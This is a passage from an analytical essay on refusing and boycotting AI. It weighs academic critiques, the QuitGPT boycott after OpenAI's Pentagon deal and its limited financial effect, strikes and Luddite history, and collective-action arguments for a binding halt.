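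That limit applies to universities as well, which exist partly to find things out. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026) accepts that astronomers will need AI to process the data from new observatories. When the result is what counts, a machine's correct answer is as good as a person's. But graduate students learn to do research by doing the routine parts that AI can now take over.

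Some critics distrust the motives of academics who argue this way. Times Higher Education's *Invoking AI's harm to critical thinking is a weak defence for universities* says that people with the most to lose have always resisted new technology hardest, and that AI threatens the work that gives academics their status. Having a stake is a reason to check the academics' evidence, but it doesn't refute their argument about essays. More usefully, Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, thinks AI's critics should defend values such as openness and diversity directly instead of attacking AI, since those values need defending anyway. A university that had long graded students on essays nobody enjoyed writing or reading was failing at its purpose before ChatGPT.

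### Tobacco, engines and AI

*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the academic case. It groups AI with tobacco, combustion engines and social media as products that society adopted without enough thought and came to regret. The abstract of the 2026 journal version names tobacco and petroleum. The paper's closing recommendation, quoted in Cognitive Bleed's reply, *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, is to treat AI as people have treated smoking, by quitting individually and demanding bans and regulation.

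The comparison with tobacco is strongest for research funding. Tobacco companies paid for university studies and then cited them as proof that smoking was safe. Van Rooij points out that AI companies now fund much of the academic research on AI. A university could reasonably refuse that money, or at least disclose it, even if AI turned out to be harmless.

The smoking analogy is much weaker as a comparison of harms. Smoking kills about half of the people who never quit, and there is no safe way to smoke, whereas the learning experiments found harm from one design and benefit from others. Smoking bans in public places also rest on the harm to bystanders. AI also harms bystanders, such as illustrators who lose commissions and honest students who compete with classmates who cheat, but keeping AI out of one classroom doesn't protect the illustrators.

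The combustion engine is a better comparison for AI. It did a great deal of good and harm, and whole cities came to depend on it before anyone had measured the damage. But countries have mostly responded with emission limits, taxes and car-free streets, and only recently with plans to phase it out, so the comparison mainly supports regulating AI early.

### Schimmack's reply

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack answered the paper in *Against the “Against”*, a Replication Index post he wrote with ChatGPT's help. He agrees that uncritical use is dangerous but objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use as uncritical. He gives four examples of good use. Researchers who are weak in statistics can ask an AI model about methods and assumptions. Students can practice arguing against it, or get an introduction to a difficult text before reading the original. Non-native English speakers, including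 Schimmack himself, can polish their prose so that reviewers judge their ideas.

It is hard to object to the last example on grounds of skill, since the ideas are still the author's. The others depend on people knowing when they are using AI critically, and they often don't. Among O'Brien's scientists, the best single predictor of feeling productive with AI was how many lines of generated code a person usually accepted at once. Beginners and people who rarely tested or reviewed their code also felt more productive. AI may help these groups most, but the survey didn't measure code quality, and the Turkish students had also misjudged what the chatbot did for them.

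Shah and colleagues argue against a position close to Schimmack's, which they call "critical optimism", the belief that a technology with a harmful record will do good if people use it with the right safeguards. They cite a university syllabus that accused AI companies of "outright theft of labor" and then encouraged students to use AI because it would improve their assignments. They ask what purpose the criticism served. A critical optimist could answer that the benefit outweighs the wrong, but then the syllabus should have argued that, and better grades are a poor reason for being complicit in theft.

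Using AI critically also doesn't answer objections that have nothing to do with how people use it. An artist who thinks the training data is stolen will object just as much when someone prompts the model thoughtfully. Language on the Move's *Why critical use of AI in education might mean refusal* adds that thinking critically about a tool can lead to a decision not to use it. It also criticizes schools for bringing in AI without clear evidence or full consent from parents.

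### Dependence on a few companies

Shah and colleagues contrast a chatbot with a pocket calculator. A school buys a calculator once, and it works the same way until it breaks. A chatbot is usually sold by subscription and may collect data on students, and the company can change it or its price at any time. If teachers rebuild their courses around it, the school has little bargaining power when the contract ends. The few companies that sell chatbots also have their own goals, which may not match those of public education.

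O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in science. Most of the scientists who used AI relied on commercial chatbots, over which universities have little leverage. People can also come to depend on AI without a contract, as had the programmers who stayed out of METR's second trial.

A university can reduce its dependence on a vendor by running an open model on its own computers. That would also protect its data, but it would not help people who can no longer work without a model.

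### Inevitability

Many people who dislike AI use it because they think they have no choice. An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) traces much of the backlash to people getting AI they never asked for in their devices and software updates, along with a picture of the future they never agreed to. Watters, in *You Do Not, In Fact, Have to Hand It to Them*, calls the industry's claim that AI is inevitable profoundly anti-democratic.

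In her November 2026 talk, Watters bases her case on the work of the historian David Noble, who studied how American factories automated their machine tools after the Second World War. In one method, the machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part by hand, then repeated them. In the other, called numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions in an office. Noble argued that the Air Force and the manufacturers backed numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. It could also cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could easily make by hand, so power wasn't the only reason. Still, the people who chose it had interests of their own and could have chosen differently. In *Tech Refusal Has a Very Long History*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, the geographer Thomas Dekeyser likewise uses past resistance to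 machines to dispute the idea that technological progress is inevitable.

Shah and colleagues are less defiant. They concede that the spread of generative AI through society is "virtually impossible to stop", but argue that a particular school can still keep it out. These claims are consistent, because a school can exclude a widespread technology, as some streets exclude cars.

Showing that AI isn't inevitable removes an excuse for adopting it but doesn't give people a reason to refuse it. People who were free to choose might still choose AI. The argument supports refusal only when combined with another argument for refusing, or when people have been denied a choice. If they have been denied a choice, giving them a way to turn the chatbot off may be enough.

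### Whether refusal needs AI to fail

Refusers often say that AI doesn't work. The *Open Letter* denies that AI has "the advertised capacities", and Guest and colleagues told Radboud University that AI could not produce real academic work. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict that claim, at least for mathematics. Lyman's *The case against generative AI* (2026) lists more than 50 reasons to reject it, including that it often lowers productivity and that it will destroy the middle class. Both could be true if employers replace people with AI that does the work worse, but lower productivity makes the destruction of the middle class less likely.

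The distinction between critics who think AI is useless and those who think it is powerful matters for judging the reasons to refuse it, because AI progress affects those reasons differently. The writer Brian Merchant, in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that the distinction was useful.

| Reason to refuse | As AI improves | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It makes mistakes and wastes time | Weaker | Better models |
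| Companies copied people's work | Unchanged | Permission and payment |
| It uses too much electricity | Less per answer, perhaps more in total | Cleaner power, fewer wasteful uses |
| People lose skills | Stronger, while they still need the skills | Tools that make people practice |
| It defeats the purpose of education | Stronger, because the temptation grows | Work that students do without AI |
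| A few companies gain control | Stronger | Models that institutions run themselves |
| Nobody asked us | Unchanged | A real option to decline |

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why better automation can make the loss of skill worse. The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get, and it leaves them the hardest cases. But if the machine becomes good enough, people may no longer need the skill. Few sailors regret being unable to navigate by the stars unless their satellite signal fails. Even a perfect machine wouldn't make it acceptable to lose skills that people value in themselves, such as drawing or thinking through an argument.

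The case for refusing AI doesn't depend on the claim that AI fails. Watters calls AI a major societal problem "regardless of whether it 'works' or doesn't". Skepticism about AI's abilities doesn't lead to refusal either, because a tool that works badly gives people a practical reason to avoid it until it improves, but no reason to refuse it on principle.

Progress in AI could weaken Shah and colleagues' own version of the argument more than it first appears. They define refusal as keeping a technology out of a place when people can reasonably expect it to do "more harm than good" there. That expectation is a forecast, which good trials could overturn. They seem to accept this, since they tell educators to ask what evidence would show that refusal was no longer the best option.

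### What refusing costs

The better AI gets at a task, the more a person gives up by refusing it. The case for refusing depends largely on who bears that loss. An illustrator who draws by hand may earn less, but that is the illustrator's own decision. A hospital that refused the AI from the Swedish mammography trial would leave patients with cancers that its doctors could have found with it. A school that kept out an AI tutor like Harvard's would also be deciding for its students, and those whose families can't pay for a human tutor would lose the most.

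Refusing can hurt people in other ways. Shah and colleagues warn that teachers who refuse may be reprimanded or lose their jobs, and they don't expect everyone to take that risk. Some artists in Taylor and colleagues' study now feel they have to prove their work is real.

Several of the refusals that Shah and colleagues recommend require little of schools beyond a delay. Teachers can tell students that not using a technology is a legitimate choice. One teacher, whose district had ordered staff to attend training sponsored by an AI company, worked with colleagues and researchers to find out whether the product solved any problem they had. A superintendent can run a small pilot before signing a long contract, and a school board can demand independent research. These are close to what Schimmack would call critical use.

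Shah and colleagues model this caution on medicine, where new drugs go through years of testing before doctors may prescribe them, and those that pass are adopted. People who refuse AI for lack of evidence should therefore be ready to accept an AI tutor or scanner that does well in good trials. This doesn't apply to people who refuse because of the copied books, since a trial can't show that the authors agreed to the copying.

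## What abstaining and boycotts achieve

Someone who refuses to use AI because companies trained it on stolen books doesn't need anyone else to join them, unless they also want the companies to change. Many people already avoid AI, but most of them aren't trying to change anything.

### Who avoids AI

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they never used chatbots, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* The share ranged from 34% of adults under 30 to 77% of those 65 and over. Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons. Sixty percent cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited worry about their personal information, 45% cited distrust of the answers, and 29% cited not knowing how to use a chatbot.

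None of the five reasons was an ethical objection, so the survey can't show how many people refuse on principle. Forty percent of the non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they were not at all likely to start within a year. That group probably includes most of those who refuse on principle, along with many people who don't care and so put no pressure on companies.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June deliberately limited how much they used AI. The most common reasons were privacy and security (29%) and a preference for working the way they already did (22%). Young adults were more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. The researchers say that people who choose not to use AI don't do so because they lack skill, but 55% of the non-users in Pew's survey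 said that not knowing how to use it was at least a minor reason. The two surveys covered different groups, and people who limit their use have usually already learned how to use AI.

### Two weeks without AI

Abstaining from AI can benefit people even if no one else joins in. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socializing.

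Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company, and about 84% said they used AI most often for productivity. Some wrote that during the break they asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness was small, though. Participants also knew they were abstaining, so some may have gone out more because they expected the break to do them good.

### QuitGPT

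The best-known boycott of an AI company, QuitGPT, began in January 2026. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. Activists urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and soon added OpenAI's deals with federal agencies to their complaints. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported more than 17,000 pledges.

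The campaign grew much faster after February 27. Anthropic had insisted that any Pentagon use of its models exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The next day, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States rose 295% from the day before. The usual daily change in uninstalls is 9%. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) calls this figure "average daily churn", but an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose half of them in about a week.

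In early March, QuitGPT's organizers claimed 2.5 million participants. That figure combines people who canceled, pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), although people often call them all pledges. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* cites a campaign claim that 1.5 million had canceled paid subscriptions. The organizers later gave a lower estimate of just over 200,000 in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing. By June the participant total had reached four million, still including social media shares, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

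### How much money OpenAI lost

If every one of the 2.5 million had ended a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost

2,500,000 × $20 × 12 = $600 million a year

which is about 1.2% of its annualized revenue in November 2026. The actual loss was almost certainly much smaller, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, assumes that 5% of those who leave were paying.

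| Assumption | Revenue lost in a year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All 2.5 million end a $20 subscription | $600 million | 1.2% |
| 10 million people leave, of whom 5% were paying | $120 million | 0.24% |
| The organizers' estimate of 200,000 cancellations | $48 million | 0.1% |
| 2.5 million people leave, of whom 5% were paying | $30 million | 0.06% |

Some of those who canceled would have done so anyway, and others will have come back. A few paid for more expensive plans, but not enough to make up for those who only shared a post. When free users leave, OpenAI may even save money because it no longer pays for the computing behind their answers, although it also loses the chance to show them ads.

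These figures leave out damage to OpenAI's reputation, which seems to have mattered more. By March 3, OpenAI was renegotiating the contract. Nolan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman told staff the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new terms barred the Pentagon from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans and required a separate agreement for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Mills reported the same day that nobody had formally signed the changes. A legal expert called the new wording a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

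Four days of cancellations can't have cost OpenAI enough to force that change. Many of its own employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one researcher wrote publicly that the deal wasn't worth it. The boycott added to the company's embarrassment, but nobody can tell how much it contributed to the change. It has not won its main demands, which include an end to executives' donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds.

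### Where the users went

The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* reports that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and still 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were only about 30% higher (2.32 ÷ 1.78 ≈ 1.30).

Even that increase may not be due to the boycott. Alberto reports that ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot app market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the Pentagon deal, while Google's Gemini and other rivals gained. In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) still reported more than a billion monthly ChatGPT users.

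Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the deal, just ahead of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Some people may have kept both, since Fortune (2026) reports that one in five AI users has more than one such app. The organizers were happy for people to switch, telling Psst.org they were "not an anti-AI movement". On QuitGPT's website, they say they want to make an example of ChatGPT so that other chief executives think twice.

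Switching from ChatGPT to Claude does much less for people with other objections. Anthropic also copied books, its data centers also use electricity, and a student can use Claude to avoid learning as easily as ChatGPT. For someone who wants AI development to pause, switching moves money to a company that has since roughly doubled its pace.

### Narrow boycotts and broad ones

The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted the QuitGPT boycott in The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT*, argued that the great boycotts of the past worked because taking part was easy. In 2023, for instance, conservative Americans angry at Bud Light could buy another beer, and its sales fell by about a quarter. But boycotting one company's AI is easy because people can switch to another company's, so the boycott can hurt OpenAI without reducing the use of AI.

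Some successful boycotts were also hard on the people who took part. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's segregated buses for more than a year from December 1955, and many walked miles to work. They had made up about three-quarters of the passengers, so the bus company lost most of its customers, but segregation on the buses ended only after the Supreme Court ruled against it.

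In July 2026, nearly 150 French artists, intellectuals, lawyers and politicians called for a boycott of all generative AI. They included Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. They objected to the use of creative work without consent, environmental damage and growing insecurity in creative jobs. Clubic's *Boycotter l’IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) is sympathetic but argues that AI is now part of search engines, office software and phones, and that consumers are only part of the market. In a King's College London survey, 70% of Britons surveyed thought it would be hard or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

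A broad boycott fits the signatories' objections much better than switching apps would. But the signatories make up a tiny share of AI's customers, so anything they achieve will have to come from influencing readers, publishers and lawmakers.

### Changing what people consider normal

Abstainers may also make AI less respectable. Alberto describes an experiment that the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues published in 2018. Once groups of about 20 people had settled on a convention, the researchers planted members who pushed for a different one. The planted members failed when they made up less than a quarter of a group, but when they reached about a quarter, the whole group switched.

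ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott, so a quarter of them would have been 225 million people, about 90 times QuitGPT's total. But the experiment is a poor model of a market, because its participants earned money by matching each other's choices, whereas a person can use ChatGPT regardless of what others do. The experiment also required a minority that actively promoted an alternative. Non-users already make up half of American adults, but most of them aren't promoting one.

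Shame doesn't yet keep many people away from chatbots. Only 3% of the non-users Pew surveyed gave fear of being judged as a major reason for not using them, and 11% gave it as a minor one. Dash (2026) argues in *Why shaming people about AI slop isn’t enough to stop Big AI* that technology executives have had far more money to promote AI than critics have had to oppose it.

Norms are easier to change in a small group whose members know one another. *The Horrors Persist but So Do I… For now* is by a programmer who doesn't use language models. When a conference speaker suggested that everyone now used them, the programmer spoke up for those who don't, then spent much of the conference defending that position. The programmer later got Surfer, a software project, to ban language models, and expected the project to split as a result. Such a ban applies only to those who stay, because anyone who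 disagrees can usually copy an open-source program and develop it elsewhere.

Allowing AI can divide a community too. After the game engine Bevy adopted a new AI policy in 2026, one contributor felt too sick to write code for the engine and had not worked on a major redesign for five weeks (fallible, 2026, *It Breaks a Village*).

A ban or a canceled contract at a large institution involves much more money than an individual's decision. At the University of Edinburgh, one QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures on a petition for the university to cancel an AI contract worth over a million dollars a year. About 4,200 people with $20-a-month subscriptions pay that much in a year.

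### Strikes and machine-breaking

Workers can withhold their labor, which matters more to a company than a subscription. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, mainly over pay and staffing but also over AI. Under the contract they won, studios could not require writers to use AI, could not treat its output as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay, and had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. Writers could still use AI if the studio agreed. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts.

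The writers succeeded because the studios needed them and the union could stop its members from working. Actors also walked out in July, which halted most of the remaining production. The writers gave up months of income, far more than anyone loses by canceling ChatGPT. They won control over how studios used AI but didn't get it removed. Their bargaining power depended on AI being unable to replace them. If AI learns to write scripts that audiences like as much as theirs, a later strike will be less of a threat, so workers in other fields have a reason to negotiate early.

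The Luddites tried something similar without legal protection. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers smashed machines, often targeting employers who had cut wages or used the machines to make shoddy goods, and leaving others alone. Unions were illegal, so the workers couldn't bargain openly. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called their method "collective bargaining by riot". Some employers in Nottinghamshire raised wages for a time, but the workers had no way to secure those raises in an enforceable contract like the one the writers later won. The government sent thousands of soldiers, made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and hanged 17 men at York the following January. The Luddites used machines every day and objected to the terms on which employers introduced new ones, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes technology.

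### Refusing to build

The people who build AI are harder to replace than its users. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) argues that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than restrain them, and that some AI workers can influence international politics themselves. QuitGPT's organizers also hope to encourage AI companies' employees to demand change.

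Protests by a company's staff can win concessions, but these may not last. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

A single resignation, such as Coxon's, slows a company only slightly, though it can draw a lot of attention. Some people who leave don't expect to slow anything. The programmer Chad Whitacre announced in August 2026 that he was leaving the technology industry to live offline, with AI as "the last straw", according to Willison (2026). Whitacre hopes to help preserve a way of life that people may need again, which could be worthwhile even if every AI company continues as before.

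Workers at AI companies may also be losing bargaining power. If agents take over more of the research, as they are doing at OpenAI, managers will need fewer people to keep a project going after a walkout.

### Leaving or staying to influence

A common objection to refusing AI is that it gives up influence. Cecile (2026) makes this case in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, though she shares most of the refusers' complaints, including surveillance, lost jobs, exploited creators and fading skills. She writes that "we cannot uninvent it, we cannot boycott it out of existence", and that people can barely regulate it in any way that matters. She thinks refusal might help but won't be enough, and that people should adapt to AI even if they don't adopt it.

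Majors (2026) argues in *Make AI Boring Again (xpost)* that people learn to govern a tool by using it. She asks whether people who refuse to use AI plan to "abandon it to whoever has fewest scruples".

The Pentagon dispute partly supports her view, since Anthropic lost the contract and OpenAI took its place within hours. But Anthropic's refusal still affected the terms. After OpenAI's staff and the public drew attention to it, OpenAI accepted surveillance limits like those Anthropic had sought.

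Refusers such as Bender and Muldowney (2026) answer that responsible use of AI is an untenable compromise. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, they say they are criticizing the companies and their systems, not the character of users. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that AI will not inevitably be everywhere "if enough of us don’t engage", but acknowledges that this would require organizing huge numbers of people. In *‘Nobody wants a robot to read them a story!’*, Bender said that a boycott suggested organized political action, and added, "sure, why not?"

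Majors's argument is much stronger for insiders than for ordinary users. A researcher who leaves an AI company may give up a say in how it tests its models, but someone who stops asking ChatGPT for recipes gives up almost no influence over OpenAI. People can also help regulate a product they don't use, as nonsmokers did with tobacco. Critics do need to know what current AI can do, but they can learn that from a few tests or from people who use it.

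People can complain as well as leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that companies pay more attention to complaints from customers who could go elsewhere. He also warned that when leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and nobody remains to push for improvement.

### A halt that binds everyone

People may keep using AI even if they would all be better off if everyone used less, which economists call a collective-action problem. Suppose a million people each save $1,000 worth of time a year with AI, and each person's use does $3,000 of harm, spread evenly over the whole group. Someone who stops loses $1,000 and avoids only 0.3 cents of harm. If everyone stopped, each would still lose $1,000 but would avoid $3,000 of harm.

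Still, on these figures, each refuser spares the group $3,000 of harm at a cost of $1,000, which gives anyone who cares about other people a good reason to refuse. But the calculation assumes that nobody takes the refuser's place. While AI chips are scarce, a company can use the capacity that one customer gives up to serve another or to train its next model. If that replaced 80% of the lost use, the refuser would prevent only $600 of harm at the same cost.

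Replacement is a bigger problem when the worry is superintelligence, because only one company needs to build it. If four of five leading companies stopped, the fifth might take longer without their competition, but the danger would remain. Campaigners for a pause therefore want a rule that applies to everyone. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, a student who put her astrophysics degree on hold to volunteer for Pause AI, which wants to halt development of artificial general intelligence until effective regulation is in place. Her own choice to use or avoid chatbots makes almost no difference to that goal.

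The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, combined individual action with binding rules. *How Change Happens* (2026) recounts that two chemists predicted in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and that the industry hired lobbyists and called the scientists alarmists. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. But other countries and other uses offset the reduction, and by the late 1980s world production was back near its earlier peak. It fell for good only after the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, making it expensive to refuse to join.

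Consumers had shown politicians that people would accept a ban on CFCs, and had given companies a reason to look for substitutes. People who refuse to use AI could also show politicians that people would accept a ban, but it would be harder for them to give companies a reason to look for substitutes. A spray can works about as well with another gas, while people who want what a chatbot does have few options other than another chatbot. Governments would also worry a great deal about a rival that secretly kept training AI, whereas one that secretly kept making CFCs posed little military threat.

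A binding halt would be harder to reverse than a personal refusal. Someone who refuses AI can change their mind the next day if they turn out to be wrong, but a treaty takes years to negotiate and may take as long to undo.
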